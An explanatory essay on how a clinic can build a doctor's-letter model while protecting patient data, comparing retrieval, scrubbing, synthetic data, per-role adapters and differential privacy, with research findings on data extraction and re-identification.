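The clinic wants a model that turns a doctor's notes into a letter in the house style. It could first try a general model, with the letter template and a few invented sample letters in the prompt. If the model also needs facts from a patient's file, retrieval can supply them without changing the model's weights. The letters stay in a database, split into short passages. When a doctor makes a request, software identifies the letters that doctor may read, searches them for related passages and adds the best matches to the prompt.

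Searching the letters at query time, instead of training the model on them, avoids two problems that fine-tuning creates. The software checks permissions at every query, so a receptionist barred from psychiatric letters gets answers based only on the other letters. When Anna Lindqvist asks the clinic to delete a letter, the clinic removes it from the database and the search index, and later searches cannot find it. Copies may remain in backups and conversation logs, so the clinic has to clear those too.

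The software has to check the user's permissions before it passes any text to the model. If it retrieves everything and tells the model not to show psychiatric letters to receptionists, the letters are already in the prompt, and only the model's alignment keeps a receptionist from seeing them.

Retrieval can also leak private information. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which attackers extracted private text that a system had placed in the model's prompt. The membership attack that Makhlouf and colleagues studied can reveal whether a document is in the database. Permission checks don't help when a doctor who is allowed to read Anna's whole record asks for a note to her employer and the model mentions her epilepsy. But an attack on the prompt reaches only the passages retrieved for that user, whereas a fine-tuned model may hold traces of every letter and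 exposes them to everyone who can query it.

Fine-tuning is still worth considering when the clinic needs a small model that runs on its own computers, or a style that instructions can't convey. In the hospital study by Szep and colleagues, fine-tuning greatly improved the follow-up plans. A larger model with good instructions might do nearly as well, so the clinic should test one before fine-tuning. It can also fine-tune for style on letters without personal details and retrieve the facts when it needs them.

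### Choosing the documents and fields

If the clinic does fine-tune, it may not need all 20,000 letters. It can train on 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000, and stop when the model's drafts no longer improve. It can also leave out whole categories, such as psychiatric letters, if the model will never have to write them.

Before training, the clinic can also replace details within each letter, such as Anna's phone number and insurance reference, with labelled slots. The model doesn't need to learn these details, because the office software already stores them and can fill the slots after the model has written a letter. The doctor's notes need the same treatment as the finished letters, since Szep and colleagues extracted names that had appeared only in the inputs.

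Removing some people's details can also protect the people whose details remain. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on ten versions of the text containing 10% to 100% of the addresses. They gave each model the same 25,000 short prompts from ordinary web pages. Using sampling, they extracted 283 addresses from the model trained on all of them, but only 57 from the model trained on half. Addresses in all ten versions also became easier to extract as the researchers added others, by a factor of more than seven in the largest case.

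The surrounding text was the same in all ten versions, so this result supports removing phone numbers from letters more than it supports training on fewer letters.

Shared names explain part of the effect. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that a model did not reveal just after training on them but did reveal after further training. When they removed the later training text that contained names from those addresses, the model revealed only 10 of them. Training on Anna Berg's address might therefore lead a model to reveal Anna Lindqvist's.

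Removing some people's details can also expose other people's. In another experiment, the researchers deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the base model again on the rest. The new model revealed addresses that the first had not. They had to repeat this four times before the same prompts extracted nothing. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained without any deletions exposed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result. The newly exposed addresses had been fairly predictable to the original model, which suggests they were close to being extracted from the start.

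The study covered only email addresses, and the size of the effect for patient letters is unknown. But if the clinic retrains its model without Anna's letters, it should repeat its leakage tests for all patients, because a test for her details alone would miss any new leaks of other patients' details.

### Removing duplicates

In the Enron experiment by Al Sahili and colleagues, phone numbers in repeated emails leaked far more often. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas and colleagues (2023) also found that details occurring more often leaked more.

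Exact copies are easy to find by comparing short fingerprints computed from each file. Near-copies, such as a reply that quotes an earlier letter in full, require software that searches for long shared passages. However, Krčo and colleagues point to research in which models memorised text from versions that differed considerably, and they warn that very strict removal can make a model less useful.

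The clinic could also cap the number of letters per patient. Thirty letters about Anna repeat her name, birth date and diagnosis even if no two of them share a paragraph. Removing duplicates isn't enough by itself, because in the Enron experiment the model still output many phone numbers that appeared only once in the training data.

### How scrubbing tools find names and numbers

Scrubbing means finding personal details in text and masking or replacing them before training. The simplest tools use pattern rules to find details with fixed formats, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Others use lists of names and places, which catch "Lindqvist" but may also mask "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease". A named-entity tagger, a model trained on hand-labelled text, uses context to label each word as part of a name, a place, a date or none of these.

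A general language model can also find identifying details. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) gives the model a note in chunks of 2,000 characters and asks it to list the identifying details. Software then masks each listed detail in the note, ignoring any that the model made up. The system runs on a single workstation, so no text has to leave the hospital. If any part fails, the system returns nothing, so that nobody mistakes a partly cleaned note for a finished one.

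Burkin developed the system on intensive-care nursing notes whose publishers had replaced the real details with realistic false ones. The individual methods did very differently:

| Method | Identifying details found | Masks that covered an identifying detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Tagger trained on clinical notes | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Tagger and language model together | 98.7% | 57.1% |

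The tagger found 19 of the 23 places that the language model had missed, but when the two were combined, more than 40% of the masks covered ordinary text. When Burkin asked the language model to review its own findings, the results got worse because it rejected about a quarter of the genuine details.

On notes held back for the final test, the full system missed 10 of 889 details, or 1.1%. That is a good result, but if each of the clinic's 20,000 letters has ten details and the system misses each one with the same probability, about one letter in ten will still contain at least one, and about 2,250 details will remain in total. The system found 95.3% of the details in hospital discharge summaries, so the clinic can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of document will hold for its own.

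Many of the details that scrubbing misses are specific to one institution. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested scrubbing methods on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. With general instructions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of the details. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were local identifiers, such as the abbreviation "TCH" or the name of a hospital building. When the researchers described these kinds of identifier in the prompt, misses of this kind fell to 13 without any fine-tuning.

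The hospital's trained annotators had also missed such identifiers. The language models masked 414 items that the annotators had not labelled, and an expert who reviewed 49 of these judged every one to be identifying. A scrubber that scores well against human labels may therefore miss the same identifiers that the annotators missed.

Unlike a general tool, the clinic already knows its patients' details, so it can search each letter for that patient's name, birth date and phone number. Burkin's toolkit has a component for this, although the tests didn't use it. An exact search will still miss misspellings, nicknames and the names of relatives who aren't in the record.

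### What a common scrubber left in the text

Lukas and colleagues tested scrubbing on fine-tuned GPT-2 models and measured 0% leakage. But they used the same tagger to scrub the training text and to count the leaks, so if it missed a surname in a letter, it would probably miss it in the model's output too. The 0% result therefore does not prove that scrubbing is safe, and Lukas and colleagues conclude that it reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

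Furukawa and Oprea could check a scrubber more directly, because they had invented the personal details in their medical and legal conversations and knew what they were. They used Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft. On the medical data, counting a detail as masked even if the mask had the wrong label, the results were:

| Type of detail | Details masked | Masks that covered a real detail |
|---|---|---|
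| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Person's name | 100% | 69% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |
| Date | 100% | 13% |

Furukawa and Oprea write that nearly half of the location mentions stayed unmasked. In their figures, the share is 38%, or 47% if mislabelled masks also count as misses. Either share is a serious gap, since cities were among the details their attack recovered most often.

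Presidio masked all of the dates, but 87% of what it masked as dates was something else, including medication quantities. A model trained on letters with masked doses could learn to leave doses out.

Standard measures showed little of the damage. On the medical data, perplexity rose only from 2.37 to 2.47. But in tasks that need personal details, such as editing an email that contains the user's name, the share of usable answers fell from 100% to 64.3% on the medical data and to 84.8% on the legal data. This happened because the model had learned to write placeholders even when the user had supplied the name. The true loss may be larger, because any answer without a placeholder counts as usable, even if its details are wrong.

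Furukawa and Oprea report the scrubber's accuracy and the model's usefulness, but not how many details their attack could recover after scrubbing. Their results therefore show what Presidio left in the training text, without measuring how much of it a model would reveal.

Placeholders do less harm if the clinic's software fills them in afterwards, as with the slots for phone numbers, but the labels have to be right. Presidio often labelled medical facilities as people or dates, and software using those labels could insert a patient's name where the hospital's belonged. The clinic would do better to create the slots from its own records and use the scrubber only to catch what is left.

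### Identifying a patient from what remains

Suppose a scrubbed letter describes a 65-year-old woman from a town of 50,000 people who has an illness that affects one person in 20,000. The letter gives no name, but each fact narrows the search. With invented shares:

| What the letter reveals | People in the town who fit, on average |
|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 50,000 |
| Is 65 years old (1.2% of residents) | 600 |
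| Is a woman (half of them) | 300 |
| Has the illness (1 in 20,000) | 0.015 |

The calculation multiplies the town's population by each share, and assumes the illness is equally common at every age and in both sexes. An average of 0.015 means most towns of this size have nobody who fits. Since the letter shows that one such woman exists, she is almost certainly the only one, and a neighbour could recognise her. If the letter gave her age only as "in her sixties" and her location only as a region of two million people, about six women would fit, assuming people in their sixties make up 12% of the population. The UK's standard for releasing health data requires at least five possible matches.

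Patients can sometimes be identified from records that omit their names and addresses. Palacios and colleagues describe discharge data from Washington State that left out both but included hospitals, diagnoses and doctors. News reports about 81 named patients were enough to match 35 of them to one record each.

Krčo and colleagues tested how well scrubbing tools prevent re-identification. They based 100 profiles on US census data and had GPT-4.1 write a text about each, such as a transcript of a medical appointment. Every text contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as occupation or marital status. After a tool scrubbed each text, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the identifiers. The attack succeeded if it recovered the direct identifier, or if its correct guesses matched fewer than five people in the United States.

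| Tool | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% |
| Average of all tools | 44% | 69% |

Azure did best partly because it removed a lot of harmless text. When the details were in standard form, the tools usually caught the direct identifier, and most of the remaining risk came from combinations of indirect ones. On a smaller set of texts, the attack succeeded against Presidio more often in Spanish (88% of cases) than in English (48%), while Azure and GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both languages.

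Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose profiles that were easy to single out, so these rates are too high for an average patient. They are a better guide to the risk for patients with rare illnesses.

An attacker with web search can go from a description to a name. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews about the use of AI at work, based on real people with public web pages, and removed the direct identifiers. The five strongest set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Wen and Li then masked the named entities in a sample of the interviews that models could identify, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The sample excluded interviews that were already safe, and an interview counted as identified if any one of several models succeeded. The people had also advertised themselves online, which most patients have not done, although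 a patient who writes publicly about a rare illness leaves similar clues.

Scrubbing also leaves the rest of the letter for the model to memorise. If someone extracts a letter without Anna's name, they may still have a medical history that fits only her.

### Replacing details with false ones

The clinic can replace names with realistic false ones instead of masking them, which helps hide any names the scrubber misses. In a masked letter, any name still visible is real. If the scrubber instead replaces 98 of every 100 names with false ones, a reader who picks a name at random has only a 2% chance of picking a real one. Replacement doesn't help against someone who already knows Anna's name and looks for it.

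Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones can also mislead an attacker. When Wen and Li did this, the models' average accuracy at identifying people halved, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person. A clinic can replace towns and employers this way, but false diagnoses or doses would teach the model incorrect medical information.

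Replacements must be consistent within a training pair. If Anna becomes Maria Holm in both the notes and the letter, the model can learn to copy the name instead of memorising it, as with the reference codes in the OpenAI experiment.

Using the same false name for a patient across letters is riskier, because it lets a reader link them, as Lukas and colleagues warn. If Anna is Maria Holm in all thirty of her letters, anyone who recognises her in one can find the other twenty-nine. A new false name for each letter breaks this link, and this hardly affects the model, because it writes one letter at a time. For each letter, the clinic can also shift all the dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the time between an operation and a check-up. It should not keep a list that matches false names to real ones, since a thief could use it to undo the replacement.

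### Training on synthetic letters

The clinic could use one language model to write letters about invented patients and train another only on those letters. How well this protects real patients depends on which real data the generator was given. If the clinic puts Anna's letter in the prompt and asks for a similar one, the generator may change her name but keep her age, town and illness. A generator fine-tuned on the real letters may reproduce parts of them, and the clinic would then train the new model on those copies. It is safer to give the generator only the template and a list of common conditions, and to draw names and dates at random.

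Fine-tuning on generated text can also expose data from a model's original training. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) had the largest Pythia model write continuations of Enron emails, then fine-tuned smaller Pythia models on those continuations. The original training data for all of these models included the real Enron emails. After fine-tuning, the smaller models revealed more real email addresses. The size of the increase is unclear, because the abstract puts it at over 20% and the list of contributions at over 50%. Akkus and colleagues attribute the increase to the quality of the generated emails and their similarity to the original training data.

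This warning applies mainly to a clinic that has already trained a model on real letters. Continuing that model's training on realistic synthetic letters might strengthen its recall of the real ones. Starting again from the base model avoids this, although the base model may still reveal more of what it learned from the web.

Before training, the clinic should search the synthetic letters for real patients' names and numbers, and for long passages from real letters. That search won't find a real patient's unusual combination of age, town and illness if it appears under a false name. Developers can also generate the text under differential privacy. Krčo and colleagues describe the results as promising in simple settings, but note that the method needs many documents and that stronger privacy makes the text less useful.

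### Separate adapters for different staff

Some letters may have to stay in the training data even though some staff aren't allowed to read them. The clinic can then train two adapters from the same base model, one on general letters only and one on both general and psychiatric letters. When a receptionist logs in, the server loads the adapter trained only on general letters. No prompt can extract a psychiatric letter from that adapter unless the general letters quote it.

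This applies Bhatt and colleagues' proposed rule that only people who are allowed to read every training document should use the model. The server has to choose the adapter from the user's login, and nobody should be able to change that choice by asking the model.

Storage is rarely an obstacle. A rank-16 adapter for 128 weight matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, takes up about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number.

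The clinic may need too many adapters, because four categories of letter allow up to 15 combinations of access rights, and each combination could need its own. A small category also means a small training set, and the clinic may need more passes over it to get good results, which increases memorisation. If each doctor may read only their own patients' letters, separate adapters become impractical, and retrieval is the better choice because it can check permissions for each letter.

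### Keeping less for less time

Fine-tuning leaves behind files that are easy to overlook, such as the exported letters, their scrubbed versions and the intermediate versions of the model that the software saves during training. An intermediate version can reveal details that the final one does not. In experiments by Borkar and colleagues, models kept forgetting some email addresses and learning others as training went on. Once the clinic has chosen a final version, it should delete the rest.

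The clinic can delete the training letters too and still retrain after a deletion request, because it usually has to keep the originals in its patient records. If it notes which version of the scrubbing tool it used, it can rebuild the training set from those records.

The adapter also needs an expiry date. Each year, the clinic could train a new adapter from the base model, using only letters from the past two years, and delete the old one. A letter from 2023 would then drop out of the model without anyone having to request its removal.

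## Differential privacy: the guarantee, the training method and the cost

Scrubbing leaves most of each letter in the training data. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single letter, whatever the letter contains. The clinic applies it during training, by capping each letter's influence on the weights and adding random noise. The limit is mathematical, so it also covers future attacks.

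### The definition

Imagine two versions of the clinic's training set that differ only in whether they include one particular letter about Anna Lindqvist. Researchers call such datasets neighbouring. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models, some more likely than others. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

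P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

S can be any set of results an observer might look for, such as all the models that answer a certain question with Anna's phone number. The number e is about 2.718. The privacy budget ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can become when the letter is included or, since D and D′ can swap places, when it is left out. If ε and δ were both zero, no letter could have any effect, so the model would learn nothing.

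The second number, δ (delta), is an allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and it has to be tiny. If the clinic published one of its 20,000 letters at random, it would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/20,000, because each letter has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being published. A δ of 10⁻⁵, a common choice in fine-tuning studies, is only five times smaller.

### How far an observer's odds can move

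Set δ aside, and suppose an insurer examines the model to find out whether Anna's letter was in the training data. By the rules of probability,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(this model | letter included) ÷ P(this model | letter left out)

The definition keeps the last ratio between e^−ε and e^ε. If the insurer starts with even odds, its confidence afterwards can therefore be at most

e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

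For ε = 1, this is 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or 73%. For ε = 8, it is 99.97%.

| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The same limit applies to membership tests. With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of letters outside the training set can correctly flag at most 0.27% of the training letters.

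The insurer can't get around these limits by asking more questions, reading the weights or training the model further on other data. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) calls this robustness to post-processing, meaning that nothing anyone does with the model can weaken the guarantee unless they use the letters again. By contrast, further fine-tuning can undo refusal training.

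### One training step

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, describe its steps, which change ordinary training in two places:

1. Draw a random batch of letters.
2. Compute the gradient for each letter separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
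5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights as usual.

Take a model with only two weights, a batch of four letters, and C and σ both equal to 1:

| Letter | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letter 1 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.51 | (0.5, 0.1) |
| Routine letter 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Routine letter 3 | (0.2, −0.3) | 0.36 | (0.2, −0.3) |
| Anna's letter | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |
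| Total | (7.0, 8.2) | | (1.6, 1.0) |

Anna's gradient is long because her letter contains an insurance reference that the model couldn't predict. Without clipping, her letter would determine nearly the whole update. Suppose the random noise is (−0.7, 0.4). The noisy total is then (0.9, 1.4), and dividing by four gives (0.225, 0.35). With a learning rate of 0.1, the two weights fall by 0.0225 and 0.035.

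Someone who saw the noisy total and knew the three routine letters still couldn't be sure that Anna's letter was in the batch. Without her letter, the clipped total would have been (1.0, 0.2), and noise of (−0.1, 1.2) would have produced the same result. Under the normal distribution, that result is about 1.5 times as likely with her letter as without it, so someone who started at even odds would now put the probability that it was included at 60%. If the clinic had added the same noise without clipping, her letter would have shifted the total by ten standard deviations, making its presence obvious.

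The model can still learn the house style because thousands of letters push the weights in the same direction. The total noise added is the same for any batch size, so averaging reduces it from 0.25 per weight with four letters to 0.001 with a thousand. A detail that occurs in only one letter isn't reinforced in this way.

However, the total noise grows with the number of weights. A rank-16 adapter for 128 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million trainable weights, and the noise added to them has a length of about 4,100. The sum of the clipped gradients from a thousand letters has a length of at most 1,000. Training works only because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the direction the letters' gradients share stays much the same.

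### Adding up the privacy spent

Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, and the simplest way to limit the total is to add up the amounts. Three passes over 20,000 letters in batches of 32 take 1,875 steps, so if each step used 0.01, the total would be 18.75. That figure is far too pessimistic because it assumes that every step reveals as much as its limit allows. A standard theorem lowers the total to about 2.3 if the clinic accepts a δ of 10⁻⁵, and current accounting software calculates still tighter limits.

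Developers usually choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps first, and software then calculates how much noise they need. For the same ε and δ, more passes over the letters require more noise. If the calculation assumes that batches are drawn at random but the training software works through the letters in shuffled order, the true ε may be higher than the reported one.

The budgets of separate models add up too. If the clinic trains a new adapter each year on the past two years' letters, every letter contributes to two adapters. If each adapter is trained with ε = 3, a partner hospital that keeps both has models with a combined budget of up to 6.

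### One letter or one patient

The guarantee protects one record, and the developer decides what a record is. If it is a single letter, a patient with 20 letters has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. With δ = 0, a method that protects one record at ε protects a group of k records at

kε

With ε = 1 for each letter, the ε for all 20 of Anna's letters is 20. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, the guarantee hardly limits what an observer can learn about whether she was a patient. A δ above zero weakens the guarantee further, because δ also grows with the number of letters. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the general formula for 20 letters allows a failure probability above 1, which means no guarantee. The patients with the most letters, who are often the most seriously ill, lose the most protection.

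A record can also be smaller than a letter. Some developers cut the training text into sequences of 512 tokens (about 380 words) and protect each sequence separately, so a long letter counts as several records.

Chua and colleagues tested two ways of protecting all of a person's data together. Their Enron training set had 240,173 emails, with an average of 13.2 per sender and a median of 2, but one sender had 5,049. The first method keeps at most k emails from each sender and adds enough noise for ε to cover all k together. The second draws a batch of people instead of emails. It averages the gradients from several of each person's emails, clips that average and adds noise to the total. At the clinic, all of Anna's letters together could then move the total by no more than C, the same limit as for a patient with one letter.

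They fine-tuned adapters for the smallest GPT-2 model and measured perplexity on other emails, where lower is better:

| ε for each sender | Capping emails per sender | Drawing people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |
| No noise | 19.53 | 18.64 |

The two methods performed almost equally well, and protecting whole people raised perplexity substantially with either. The increase was smaller on a dataset of book summaries, where drawing people (in this case, books) gave a perplexity of 27.0 at ε = 8, compared with about 24.1 without noise. Capping is easier to add to existing software, but Chua and colleagues found it more sensitive to the choice of C. The best cap also depended on the privacy budget. At ε = 1, a cap of five emails per sender worked better than ten because the extra noise outweighed the benefit of the extra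 text.

### What it costs in accuracy

Before 2021, language models trained with differential privacy usually performed poorly or had privacy budgets too large to mean much. Two papers that year showed that fine-tuning an existing model could do much better. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) tested whether RoBERTa-Large, a model for classifying text, could judge if one sentence follows from another. It scored 87.8% with ε = 6.7 and 90.2% without privacy. On a text-generation task, GPT-2's score for overlap with reference texts rose from 38.5 for the smallest model to 43.8 for the largest, compared with 48.1 without privacy. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reported strong results at ε = 3 and ε = 8 if developers chose the training settings well.

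Classification needs only a few broad patterns, which many examples share. Writing accurate text is harder. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained adapters for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, about as many documents as the clinic has letters. Of these, 355 covered AI and science topics and were too recent for GPT-J's original training data. The researchers gave each model the titles of these articles, had it write the text, and used software to check every claim against the real article. The share of correct claims was:

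| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning added 4.8 percentage points. Less than one point of that gain remained with ε = 16, and none remained with ε = 8. The differences are small, and the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 was not statistically significant on AI topics. But human reviewers saw the same tendency. Among the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% with ε = 16.

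The private models made things up in place of what they had failed to learn, rather than just leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which spreads a model's predictions over more tokens, including wrong ones. Perplexity can hide the problem. On many science topics, the private model had better perplexity than the ordinary one but made more false statements.

The clinic wants some of this loss, because the model shouldn't learn facts about Anna from her letter. The facts for a new letter come from the doctor's notes in the prompt, and the study didn't test whether differential privacy makes a model worse at copying from its prompt. The clinic would need to check that itself, along with how often the model fills gaps in the notes with invented details.

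Results on medical text are mixed. In the hospital study by Szep and colleagues, differential privacy reduced performance slightly on follow-up plans and severely on pathology reports. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) compared untuned, ordinarily fine-tuned and privately fine-tuned versions of two small models on medical questions. For GPT-2, fine-tuning improved three of four tasks, and differential privacy removed part of the gain. For Qwen-3-0.6B, the untuned model did best on every task. It scored 57.4% on clinical knowledge, compared with 26.8% after fine-tuning, and most of the drop came from fine-tuning itself rather than from differential privacy. A clinic that compares its private model only with an ordinarily fine-tuned one could miss that the untuned model works better than both.

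### Computing time and tuning

Ordinary training needs only the combined gradient of a batch, but DP-SGD has to measure and clip each example's gradient, which takes more time and memory. Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that training can take up to 20 times as long. A run that takes a day and costs $50 would then take up to 20 days and cost up to $1,000. Newer software is faster. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) also introduced ghost clipping, which saves memory when clipping the gradients of large models.

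The clinic also has to choose C, the batch size, the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights to train. If C is too low, clipping removes much of what the model could learn from the letters, and if it is too high, training adds too much noise, because the noise grows with C. Each trial on the real letters takes computing time, and choosing the best result also uses privacy budget, because the choice depends on the letters.

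Sha and colleagues avoid drawing on the privacy budget repeatedly by using part of it once, to generate synthetic training data under differential privacy. They then use the synthetic data to decide which layers of the model to train. For each candidate set of layers, they simulate the most harmful noise of the expected size and measure how well the model still performs. For OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, this raised average accuracy on four language tasks from 64.99% to 67.34% at ε = 5. They still describe the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial.

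Training fewer weights means less noise in total, and Sha and colleagues report that LoRA gives better results than training all the weights under the same privacy budget. But in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) found that full fine-tuning gave the best overall balance between privacy and performance, followed by LoRA and P-tuning, which trains a short sequence of artificial prompt tokens. They advise against prefix-tuning, a related method, because it did so badly. They tested GPT-2 models with at most 1.5 billion weights, so the ranking may differ for larger models.

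Das and colleagues go further and suggest that LoRA without noise protects nearly as well as DP-SGD, with much less computation. They based this on the models' loss on sensitive tokens and on planted canaries, mainly in simulated customer dialogues and invented biographies. But Du and colleagues found that LoRA without noise let the model memorise their canary completely, and adapters also leaked many phone numbers in the Enron experiment by Al Sahili and colleagues. Without noise, LoRA also gives no guarantee in untested cases.

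### VaultGemma and private pretraining

Private fine-tuning normally starts from a base model trained without differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, describes a model with one billion weights trained with differential privacy from the beginning. The developers used the same 13 trillion tokens of text as for Gemma 2 27B, an earlier Google model. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

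To keep the noise small relative to the signal, they used batches of about 518,000 sequences and ran the training on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. The noise in each averaged gradient had a standard deviation of about a millionth of C per weight. The clinic can't do this because its whole archive would fill less than 4% of one such batch.

Even with these resources, VaultGemma performed far worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size:

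| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma's developers say it is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. But Ramesh and colleagues also compared VaultGemma with a Gemma 2 model that was trained on the same mixture of data and has twice as many weights, and VaultGemma again made more false statements. On the science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2. GPT-2 XL reached 39.1%, although OpenAI released it before any of those articles existed.

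The developers ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million samples from the training data. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model produced some. This test would miss short memorised details such as a phone number, but the guarantee covers those too.

Repeated text has less protection because each copy counts as a separate record. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Ignoring δ, the group bound gives seven copies of a sequence a combined privacy budget of 14.

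### The dispute over large budgets

Many private fine-tuning studies use budgets of 8 or more, at which the formal limit on an observer's confidence is close to 100%. Critics argue that such a guarantee means very little. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) found that, as the budget increased, the theoretical limit became useless well before the researchers' attacks could detect any leakage, and while the budget was still too small to train acceptable models. It also warns that "Attacks only get better". *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) raises the concern that organisations may use the label "differential privacy" to suggest protection that a large budget doesn't guarantee. The US standards agency NIST published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy, partly because vendors may promise that their software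 makes it impossible to re-identify anyone.

Supporters reply that measured leakage is often low even with a large privacy budget. Du and colleagues planted copies of a sentence containing a secret code, so that these copies made up 0.25% of the training set. Models trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA memorised the code as strongly as the test could measure. Differentially private training at ε = 50 sharply reduced the code's exposure, although the formal guarantee is practically meaningless at that level. In a membership test on GPT-2 XL, the AUC was 0.978 after ordinary full fine-tuning and about 0.58 with differential privacy. A stricter budget hardly lowered it further.

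One reason for the difference is that the guarantee assumes an attacker who knows every training record except one. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) shows mathematically that an attacker who is unsure about the rest of the data can learn less. An insurer with one of Anna's letters is in this position, because it doesn't have the clinic's other 19,999.

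The protection a given ε provides also depends on the number of possible answers. Cyffers gives the example of a survey method that protects people by sometimes replacing their true answer with a random one. With two possible answers and an ε of about 1.1, the method reports the truth 75% of the time. If people choose among 3,790 emoji instead, the same ε makes the report wrong 99.92% of the time, and reporting the truth 75% of the time would require an ε of about 9.3. An ε that seems far too high can therefore provide ordinary protection when there are thousands of possible answers.

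The same reasoning applies to Anna's details. With δ set aside, an attacker's chance of success can be at most e^ε times the chance of guessing right without the model:

| What the attacker wants to know | Chance of a correct guess | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her date of birth, among 29,000 | 0.003% | 0.009% | 10% |
| Her phone number, among ten million | 0.00001% | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

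At ε = 8, the guarantee makes it very hard to recover a patient's phone number that appears in only one letter, but it doesn't rule out an attacker becoming nearly certain whether that letter was in the training data. It also offers little protection if the attacker has already narrowed the number down to two candidates. If the number appears in 20 of the patient's letters and the clinic applies the guarantee only to single letters, the combined privacy budget is ε = 160, which is too high to give any useful protection.

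A single ε describes the noise only crudely. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) instead use the full trade-off between an attacker's false positives and missed records. They applied this method to state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which had ε = 10.6. Under a standard calculation, the release could improve an attacker's chance of inferring a personal attribute by more than 99 percentage points. Under theirs, the improvement is at most 52 points, and for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 it is less than 0.001 points.

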